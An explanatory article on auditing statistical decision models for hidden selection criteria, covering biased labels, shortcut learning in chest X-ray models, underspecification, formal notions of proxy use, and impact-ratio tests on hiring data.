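# Auditing opaque decision systems for hidden selection criteria

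## How a decision model comes to select on something nobody chose

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to sort people. The model takes a loan request, a résumé or a medical record and returns a score, and a rule turns the score into a decision, such as refusing a loan, interviewing an applicant or offering a patient a nurse. The model and the rule together form a decision system. Auditing the system means finding out which properties of a case change its decisions. Each such property is a selection criterion, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers include some criteria on purpose. Hidden criteria are those that come in through training, without the developers choosing them or knowing about them. They can arise in at least four ways.

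### From past cases to a decision

Developers of these models seldom write the scoring rule by hand. They gather past cases and split each one into inputs and a label. The inputs are the information the model will receive, such as age, diagnosis codes, the words of a résumé, or the pixels of an X-ray. The label is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, such as "was hired" or "cost of care". Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model in many small steps to bring its predictions closer to the labels. It rewards correct predictions regardless of which inputs they were based on, so the model can come to rely on any input that helps predict the label.

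The developers then test the model on a random share of the cases that they held back from training, comparing its predictions with the recorded labels. This protects against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-back cases come from the same collection as the training cases, with the same gaps, oddities and labelling method.

Finally, whoever runs the system sets a threshold on the score. A stricter threshold lets fewer people through but doesn't change how the model ranks them.

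### Secret models and opaque models

Outsiders often cannot see how a decision system works because its owner keeps the model secret. Publishing the model would end the secrecy, but the model could still be opaque, meaning that nobody, including its developers, can understand it by inspecting it.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments use partly by whether an expert can read the rule that training produced. It classes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as readable. A county in Pennsylvania uses this tool to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of the inputs, so an auditor can look up the weight on each one. The paper classes deep neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees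 whose votes the model combines) as unreadable, because an expert can see every number in them and still not learn the rule. The boundary is gradual, since a person can't follow a regression with thousands of variables either.

A bank's secret ten-line formula may be easy to understand once disclosed, but a neural network can remain just as opaque after a company publishes every weight. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that auditors of an opaque model have to work indirectly, by testing its behaviour. An auditor has black-box access if they can only submit cases and see the outputs.

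Organisations now also build decision systems on general-purpose models trained by outside companies, such as large language models. According to the same typology, an organisation that finds a discriminatory result in such a system may be unable to tell whether the result comes from the training data, the model's design or its own instructions to the model.

### A label that stands for something else

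American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses more appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims data, including each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers had deliberately left race out. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

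The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The model predicted this about equally well for Black and White patients, so a check against spending alone would have found little to report. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

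Spending depends on how ill a person is and on how much care they manage to get. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own treatment of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending accurately has to rank someone who gets little care below an equally sick person who gets a lot. When the developers chose cost as the label, they unintentionally made easy access to care a criterion for admission to a programme for the sick. The harm has little to do with opacity, because a one-page formula that predicted cost equally well would have caused it too.

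To estimate the harm, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors' discretion had corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who actually enrolled. In further simulations, their share was 18.3 per cent when patients were drawn at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 per cent when those with the worst predicted health in each band were chosen.

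An experiment provides the best evidence that the label was the cause. The team trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs falling on the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
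|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three predict about equally well by the usual measures, and a reasonable developer could have defended any of them, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. After the team contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

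Researchers still use this case to test methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a way to identify the distorted label from only 1,024 patient records, provided the records are already divided by race. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable and well-measured quantity, and so the model would have passed too.

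### A shortcut in the data

Even when the label is sound, a model may select on something irrelevant in the inputs that happens to predict it. Researchers call this a shortcut, and the clearest examples come from chest X-rays.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

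A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Part of the explanation is that knowing a patient's hospital is enough to score well on the joint test. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, with no information about their lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the joint model's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

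Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 0.815 is a rough figure (the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885). The hospitals also differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of those rates, the team assembled artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test. With a roughly tenfold difference, its score rose on its own test but not in Indiana. A developer who chose between the models by test score would therefore have picked the one that relied on the shortcut.

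Two years later, the rush to detect COVID-19 from X-rays produced a purer case. Several groups took their positive images from one source and their negatives from another, so every systematic difference between the sources coincided with the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from a collection that volunteers had assembled largely from figures in scientific publications, and their 112,120 negatives came from the NIH. The model did very well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

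The team then looked for what the model relied on using heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some of the marked areas lay in the lungs, but others lay on the laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the body is which. The style of these letters differed between the sources. Because a heat map gives only a hint, the team tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. The team also swapped a thousand random patches of the same size, and the markers changed the output significantly more than those patches did. The test used only one pair of images, but it is direct evidence that a printed letter was a selection criterion.

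Testing a model at another hospital catches some of these problems, but not all. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can also detect a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, even at new hospitals. If either of those correlates with the disease at both hospitals, a model that relies on it will pass the outside test as well. Their second dataset was more carefully sourced, with positives and negatives from the same Spanish region, but models trained on it also did well on images from the same source and badly on images from elsewhere.

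Later work suggests that curation makes some difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in several COVID-19 image collections. It found them in a popular open collection but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still describes shortcut learning as a problem, one not limited to COVID-19 or to certain kinds of model, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

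### Past decisions as the label

An employer has a record of whom it hired, but rarely of who would have done the job well. A model trained on that record learns to imitate the people who made the decisions. If they favoured some property of the applicants, knowingly or not, a model that imitates them well will favour it too. The labels are accurate, but they record hiring decisions rather than how well each applicant would have done the job.

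The standard example is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with five people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models handled some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés and gave applicants one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men.

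By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system's ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical posts were not neutral between men and women. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing common programming languages. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", although nobody at Amazon had chosen them as criteria.

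The engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms they had found. Dastin's sources said this did not rule out other ways of sorting candidates that might prove discriminatory. Many of the 50,000 terms available to the models could serve as a proxy, an input that carries information about another property, in this case the applicant's sex. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models also recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results.

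This is the most famous case of its kind, but it has the least evidence behind it. The sources were anonymous and Amazon published no data, so nobody outside the company knows how large the penalty for "women's" was. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the model as an opaque neural network, a detail absent from the Reuters account. Dastin also did not specify the training label. If the label was whether an applicant was hired, the models copied the recruiters' choices. If the models only learned what a typical past résumé looked like, they copied the applicant pool, and a preference for men could have arisen even with perfectly fair recruiters. Auditors would need to know which of these happened, because the remedies differ.

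### Many rules, one test score

In the cases so far, the hidden criterion came from something in the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) showed that a hidden criterion can also depend only on chance during training.

Their argument starts from what a test measures. Write f for a trained model, X for the inputs and Y for the label, and let P be the distribution of cases from which both the training set and the test set come. The test estimates the model's average error,

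R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(X) when the label is Y, and E is the average over cases drawn from P. The formula also shows why the earlier failures passed unnoticed. The health programme's problem was in Y: the test compared predicted cost with actual cost, and illness appeared nowhere in the comparison. In the X-ray studies the problem was in P, since the test images carried the same hospital marks as the training images. A hiring model that copies biased decisions gets full credit from a test that consists of more such decisions.

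Underspecification is a third possibility, and it remains even when nothing is wrong with Y or P. Many models f may have almost the same R(f). Training returns one of them, and which one can depend on details that developers regard as arbitrary, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. If some of those models rely on a property that ought not to matter and others do not, the test cannot distinguish between them.

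Underspecification differs from a shortcut that a model needs in order to be most accurate on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks carry real information about the doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model on the training data has to use them, and every retrained model would presumably use them too. Under underspecification, a model without the unwanted criterion would score just as well, but training may not produce it.

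To see how often this happens, the team trained the same model repeatedly, changing little but the random seed, and tested the copies on cases designed to reveal whether they relied on a particular feature. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs performed similarly on the ordinary test. But on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, their results varied more than sampling error would explain.

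The language experiment is closer to hiring. The team took BERT, an early language model, small by present standards, trained it from scratch five times, and adapted each version twenty times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All hundred models had an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The team then measured how closely each model's readings of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in the profession that a sentence mentioned. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was only 0.08 on the first task and 0.21 on the second, so accuracy was a poor guide to which models relied on gender stereotypes.

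Models trained on the medical records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs came to depend on an unwanted property, the hospital's routine. Researchers built fifteen versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using three closely related network designs with five random seeds each. All fifteen scored similarly on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, and performance fell by different amounts for different versions. In two versions that differed only in their seed, these changes pushed many risk scores across the alert threshold, mostly for different patients at different times. Both versions depended on when and how staff ordered tests, one far more than the other. In a preliminary check, a version trained without the time stamps did as well as the others on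 the ordinary test.

An auditor of such a system is therefore examining one set of weights. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result of this kind applies only to the individual trained model, not to its design or training method. If the developer retrains next month on the same data with a new seed, the new model may lack the criterion the auditor found or use one the auditor ruled out.

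## What it means to say that a model selects on something

An auditor who reports that a lending model "selects on ethnicity" can mean at least four things. The ethnic mix of the people it approves may differ from that of the people it refuses. Changing the ethnicity on an application may change the decision. The model may never receive anyone's ethnicity but get much the same information from postcodes. Or it may infer ethnicity in its internal calculations and use the result. These claims need different evidence, and an auditor who has established one may still be wrong about the others.

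### Four claims

D is the decision, equal to 1 if a case is selected and 0 if it is rejected, and A is the property in question.

The claim of **difference** is that selected and rejected cases differ in A:

Pr(A = a | D = 1) ≠ Pr(A = a | D = 0) for some value a.

The upright bar means "among cases where". Anyone with a list of decisions and a record of A can check whether selection rates differ with A, as audits based on impact ratios do when they compare groups. But the rates can differ even if A has no influence on the decisions. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain income and ignores whether they own a car. Car owners tend to earn more, so the lender approves 80 per cent of owners and 40 per cent of everyone else, even though adding a car to an application would not change the decision.

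The claim of **direct effect** is that changing A alone changes the decision. With Z for all the other inputs, there are some values a, a′ and z for which

Pr(D = 1 | do(A = a, Z = z)) ≠ Pr(D = 1 | do(A = a′, Z = z)).

Here "do" means setting the values rather than waiting for cases that happen to have them. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, explains why setting and observing give different answers. Observing that an applicant owns a car also tells us something about their income, but writing a car into the application does not. Setting and observing give the same answer once every input is fixed, because car ownership then adds no further information.

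An auditor can therefore run a paired test, submitting the same application twice with one entry changed. In a picture or a letter, the auditor edits the part that shows A, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the printed markers on two X-rays. Records of past decisions are a poor substitute. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* shows that criteria based on observation alone cannot determine whether a protected attribute directly influences a prediction in this way.

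The claim of **proxy use** is that the model does not receive A, or ignores it, but acts on it through something else. There is some P, either a single input or a combination of several, for which

A model selects on an attribute A through a proxy P if P is statistically associated with A and changing P changes the probability that the model selects a case (D = 1). Formally, for some values a, p and p′, Pr(A = a | P = p) ≠ Pr(A = a), and Pr(D = 1 | do(P = p)) ≠ Pr(D = 1 | do(P = p′)).

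The upper line means that P carries information about A, and the lower line means that P changes the decision. Tschantz compares two sentences that are easy to confuse. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" requires only that zip code carry information about race. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" also requires that zip code change the model's decision. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives algorithms that search a model for proxies meeting both conditions, and *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) does the same for models that compute weighted sums. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives the example of an applicant's name, which often reveals gender. Under this definition, a model does not discriminate through names if the distribution of its predictions stays the same whatever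 the name is set to.

The claim of **internal use** is that the model represents A in its own calculations and relies on that representation. At a minimum, there must be some intermediate quantity R for which

Pr(A = a | R = r) ≠ Pr(A = a), and
Pr(D = 1 | do(R = r)) ≠ Pr(D = 1 | do(R = r′)),

where the auditor changes R and leaves the rest of the calculation to run as usual. Testing this takes white-box access, meaning that the auditor can inspect and alter the model's internals, for instance with steering vectors. Passing the test is weak evidence of representation, though. A quantity that helps predict a patient's sex may predict their height just as well, and it would be odd to say that the model represents both.

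### Where the claims come apart

When two inputs always move together, whether a model selects on one of them can depend on what "selects on" means. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes an artificial dataset of 6,000 items in two equal classes. One column holds the item's row number, another holds twice that number, and another holds its negative. A decision tree trained on these data splits them only once, by row number. The classes also differ in the doubled number, but changing that number alone has no effect because the tree never reads its column. The tree still uses the information in that column, since the row number carries the same information. Whether the tree represents the doubled number has no clear answer, because anything in it that tracks the row number also tracks its double.

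An auditor can find out which column the tree reads only by submitting an impossible item, in which the column that should be double the other isn't. For a model that judges applicants, that could mean an age that contradicts the date of birth. The test identifies the input the model uses, but a complicated model's response to an impossible applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

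Suppose a lender's model receives applicants' postcodes but not their ethnicity. In a segregated city, where postcode can stand in for ethnicity, the model's approval rates will usually differ by ethnicity, although another input could cancel out the difference. If the postcode changes decisions, this is proxy use. Ethnicity has no direct effect in the narrow sense, because the application contains no ethnicity to change.

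One could instead imagine changing the person's ethnicity and letting the consequences reach the application, but this raises two difficulties. First, a proxy need not be a consequence of the property it stands for (Chockler and Halpern, 2021). The religion of someone's parents is a good guide to that person's own religion, but changing the person's religion would not change the parents'. Chockler and Halpern therefore treat the causes of a sensitive property as sensitive too. Second, it is unclear what it could mean to change ethnicity "alone". In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) observe that race is embedded in many social factors that are hard to separate from it, and that some scholars have given up on causal models of discrimination for this reason. They propose treating race as a high-level summary of lower-level features. An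 auditor who adopts this approach has to say which features make up the summary before testing its effect.

**A property that the model computes but does not use.** Suppose a network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the disease is equally common in men and women and looks the same in both. A researcher can read each patient's sex from the network's internal activity, but altering that part of the activity never changes a diagnosis. All four claims are then false, although half of the test for internal use has succeeded. Being able to read a property from a model's internals is a reason to investigate whether the model uses it.

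Some properties affect a model's decisions only in combination with others. For example, a hiring model might favour career breaks in applicants for research jobs and penalise them in applicants for sales jobs. If the applicants divide evenly between the two jobs, and equally many in each have taken a break, then the model selects half of those with a break and half of those without, so breaks are equally common among selected and rejected applicants. But adding or removing a break would change the decision for every applicant. The model reads the break directly, without a proxy, and it may not represent the break separately internally. It could compute only whether the break and the job "match", which on its own doesn't indicate whether the applicant took a break.

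| Case | Difference | Direct effect | Proxy use | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doubled number | Yes | No | Yes | No clear answer |
| Ethnicity, with postcode as an input | Usually | No | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Sex, computed and ignored | No | No | No | No |
| Career break, combined with job type | No | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

The last row matters most for auditing in practice. A company could compare selection rates for people with and without career breaks every month for years and find nothing.

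### Measuring influence that runs through other inputs

Auditors usually measure an input's influence on a model by replacing that column with random values, running the model again and seeing how much accuracy falls. This measures only direct influence, so any property that the model gets entirely from other columns scores zero. If a lending model infers race from postcode, randomizing both columns doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes any other information the postcode carries about repayment.

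Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence as well, by removing from the other inputs only what they reveal about A. They start from the idea that information about A is present in the data if something can predict A from the remaining columns. So they alter those columns, as little as possible, until prediction fails. For a numerical column and a property that divides people into groups, the procedure runs as follows:

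1. Rank the people within each group by their value in the column.
2. At each rank, take the median of the groups' values. With two groups this is the midpoint.
3. Give that value to everyone at that rank, whichever group they belong to.
4. Repeat for every other column, then run the original model, without retraining it, on the altered data.

The indirect influence of A is the accuracy lost:

influence(A) = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data.

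In a simple example, eight people apply for loans, four from a northern district and four from a southern one. The model receives only each applicant's savings and approves anyone with 7,000 or more.

| Rank within district | North, original | South, original | Both, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Next | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Next | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Highest | 8 | 12 | 10 |

On the original figures, the model approves one northerner and three southerners. Suppose that exactly those four would repay, so the model's accuracy is 100 per cent. On the altered figures, it approves two people from each district, wrongly approving the northerner whose savings went from 6 to 8 and wrongly refusing the southerner whose savings went from 8 to 6. Accuracy falls to six out of eight, or 75 per cent, so the influence of district is 0.25. Scrambling a district column would have given an influence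 of zero, because the model has no such column.

To check that the information is gone, Adler and colleagues use the balanced error rate, which is the average of the groups' error rates, with each group weighted equally. In the original figures, the rule "anyone with 10 or more is from the south" has a balanced error rate of 0.25. In the altered figures, the two districts have identical savings, so every rule scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

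The method worked as intended on the artificial data. Removing the doubled number cut the tree's accuracy from 100 to 53 per cent, whereas an earlier method based on random shuffling left it at 100. Removing a column that held the same value for everyone had no effect. The team also tested the method on US census records of 48,842 people, in which education appears twice, as a category and as a number. Removing either version left 65 per cent of a decision tree's original predictions unchanged. The shuffling method left 98 per cent unchanged for one version and 92 per cent for the other, so an auditor relying on it could have concluded that education hardly mattered.

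Accuracy was a poor measure of a property's influence when the model predicted poorly. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, removing a property sometimes changed the accuracy almost at random. The team then compared the model's new predictions with its old ones instead of with the true labels, which made the ranking of properties much steadier.

A more serious limit is that the procedure alters one column at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all information about district. For example, two yes-or-no inputs might always agree for northerners and always disagree for southerners, with yes and no equally common in each column in both districts. Neither column alone contains any information about district, so the procedure leaves both unchanged, even though district can be determined exactly from the two together. A model that approved people whenever the two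 inputs agreed would select by district, approving every northerner and no southerner, but the procedure would measure district's influence as zero.

In the loan example, the lender's model may use savings simply because people with savings repay. District still gets an influence of 0.25, because savings differ between the districts. A better algorithm would not settle whether savings are a proxy for district or a criterion in their own right.

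### When an input counts as a proxy

The two-part test for proxy use is too broad. In the X-ray example, if pneumonia were more common in men, a shadow on the lung would carry a little information about sex. It would also change the diagnosis, so it would pass both parts of the test, but nobody would call it a proxy for sex. Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing", because there are so many ways to measure an association that almost any input will qualify under one of them. The result can also depend on which place they examine, since an association might be strong in the United States as a whole, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta.

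Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask why the input is useful. On their account, a neutral practice that harms a protected class is proxy discrimination when its usefulness derives, at least in part, from that harm. Using the lung shadow doesn't count, because it would indicate pneumonia just as well if men and women were equally ill. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that the account also excludes the use of postcodes, since they predict repayment through wealth and income even among people of the same race. But Hellman takes the account to require that the link with race be the only reason postcodes are useful. Under Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part" wording, using postcodes could count, but the wording leaves open how large the part must be.

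American constitutional law has looked at intent instead. In a 1979 case, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when 97.7 per cent of veterans were men. The Court declined to treat this as sex discrimination, because nothing showed that the legislature had adopted the preference in order to exclude women. Hellman notes that by this standard, a trained model would almost never count as using a proxy unless somebody had told it to.

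The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson distinguishes the "hard proxy problem" of what makes something a proxy from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of models. In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024), a talk that became a journal article in 2025, Johnson argues that a feature is a proxy for a group if discrimination against that group explains why the model picks out the people it does, and rejects definitions based on correlation or the decision-maker's intentions. A postcode is a proxy for race on this view because its link with race probably stems partly from housing discrimination and segregation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also suggests. On Johnson's account, a feature could remain a proxy after its statistical link with the group had disappeared, provided that past discrimination still explained whom it selected.

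The article's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", uses "intentional" in two senses. Nobody has to use a proxy deliberately for it to have what philosophers call intentional content, which means that it is *about* something. The history of discrimination makes a postcode about race. Johnson contrasts this with an algorithm that explicitly represents race, which Johnson regards as ordinary discrimination. That case would fit the claim of internal use.

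Hellman's best counterexample concerns life insurance. Suppose the law forbids insurers to use genetic information, and one insurer's algorithm instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because members tend to have the gene. This looks like as clear a proxy as one could find, but no history of discrimination is needed to explain the link, since people with a frightening diagnosis would seek each other out even in a perfectly just society. Johnson could reply that the case involves some other wrong, but an account on which the insurer has not used a proxy is of little help to anyone enforcing the ban.

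Hellman also questions Johnson's method. Johnson means to describe what a proxy is, yet chooses between theories partly by asking which examples feel "morally dubious". A theory chosen by moral intuition may instead be about which inputs we ought to treat as though they were race or sex. Hellman thinks this is the question worth asking anyway, and that the answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. Both points are disputed. If discriminating means treating a trait as one's own reason for acting, models hardly ever do it, because they have no reasons in that sense. If it means that the trait causes the treatment, the statistical, historical and intentional accounts of proxies all remain possible.

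Even if Johnson's theory were right, it would be awkward for an auditor, because two models with the same weights, inputs and decisions could differ in whether they use a proxy because of the history of the places where they operate. Testing the models could never reveal this difference. An auditor can instead use "proxy" in its plain descriptive sense, without the history, and report how much information an input carries about the protected property, how much it changes decisions, and how much of its predictive value remains among people who are alike in that property. It is up to a court or a legislature to decide whether the law should treat a postcode with those figures as if it were race.

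### Unexpected but legitimate criteria

The same distinction applies to selection criteria in general. Whether A affects the decision is a descriptive question, and whether it may do so is a normative one. Hellman's example is the law that nobody under sixteen may have a driving licence. The law discriminates in the descriptive sense, since it treats younger people differently because of their age, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong.

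A hidden criterion can be just as acceptable. For example, a warehouse's model for hiring night-shift workers might favour people who have worked in bakeries. Nobody chose this, and the developers learn of it only when an auditor adds a bakery job to some test applications and the scores go up. The auditor has a clear answer to the descriptive question of whether the model selects on bakery work. But the criterion is also relevant to the job, since bakers are used to starting work at three in the morning and the firm's records show that former bakers stay longer on the night shift.

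That doesn't quite settle whether the firm may use the preference for bakers. If nearly all the bakers in town are men, the preference might keep women out, and the firm would have to ask whether it could find people suited to night work another way. It should also check whether bakers stay longer at its other warehouses. The firm needs evidence from outside the model to answer these questions, and in some cases a lawyer, but nobody could have asked them before the auditor found the criterion.

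A criterion can be unfair even when people know about it. Massachusetts openly wrote its preference for veterans into law, and the preference put most women at a disadvantage for state jobs.

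## Comparing selection rates across groups

The audit that laws most often require compares groups' selection rates in a record of past decisions. The auditor doesn't need to access the model or submit test applications, and the method works equally well for decisions made by a neural network, a ten-line formula or human recruiters.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the system selects. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

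impact ratio of group g = s_g / s_h,

where s is a selection rate and h is the most selected group. Guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a disparity that deserves investigation. The rule does not define illegal discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

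The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. If a firm selects three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would have made it 1. Auditors therefore often add a two-sample z-test:

z = (s_h − s_g) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_h + 1/n_g) ).

Here n_h and n_g are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the gap between the groups' selection rates. The denominator is the typical gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of selection. Luck alone produces a z at least 1.96 away from zero about one time in twenty, so auditors usually treat a gap that large as statistically significant.

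With very large samples, the z-test can give a significant result for a difference too small to matter. If a system selects 51 per cent of 100,000 men and 50 per cent of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would care about the difference. Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96 filters out most flukes, as well as gaps this small.

### Disparities that cancel out

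Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two positions.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Lower rate divided by higher | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Position 2 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.83 | 2.7 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 | 0 |

At position 1, the system selects 340 of 600 people, so p is 0.567 and the denominator is 0.054. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by 0.054 gives a z of about 3.7. Both tests show adverse impact against group Y. At position 2, group X has the lower selection rate. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap either, but the ratio is above 0.8.

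Across the two positions combined, the groups have identical selection rates. An auditor who saw only the totals would report no disparity, even though group Y's applicants for the first job were selected at two-thirds the rate of group X's. The software favoured other members of group Y for the second job, but that does not help those who applied for the first.

Totals across positions can also show a disparity that exists at no single position. Suppose a system selects 80 per cent of applicants from every group for one position and 20 per cent for another. If group X sends 400 applications to the first and 100 to the second, and group Y does the reverse, the overall selection rates are 68 per cent for X and 32 per cent for Y. The ratio is 0.47, even though the system selects both groups at the same rate for each position.

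Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found disparities that did not show in the totals. They obtained the records of pymetrics, which screens job applicants for large employers, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the results. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

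Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications are not recommended. The researchers count these as rejections because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and recruiters cannot read them all.

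The team compared the groups across all positions combined, then position by position, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions together | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
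| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

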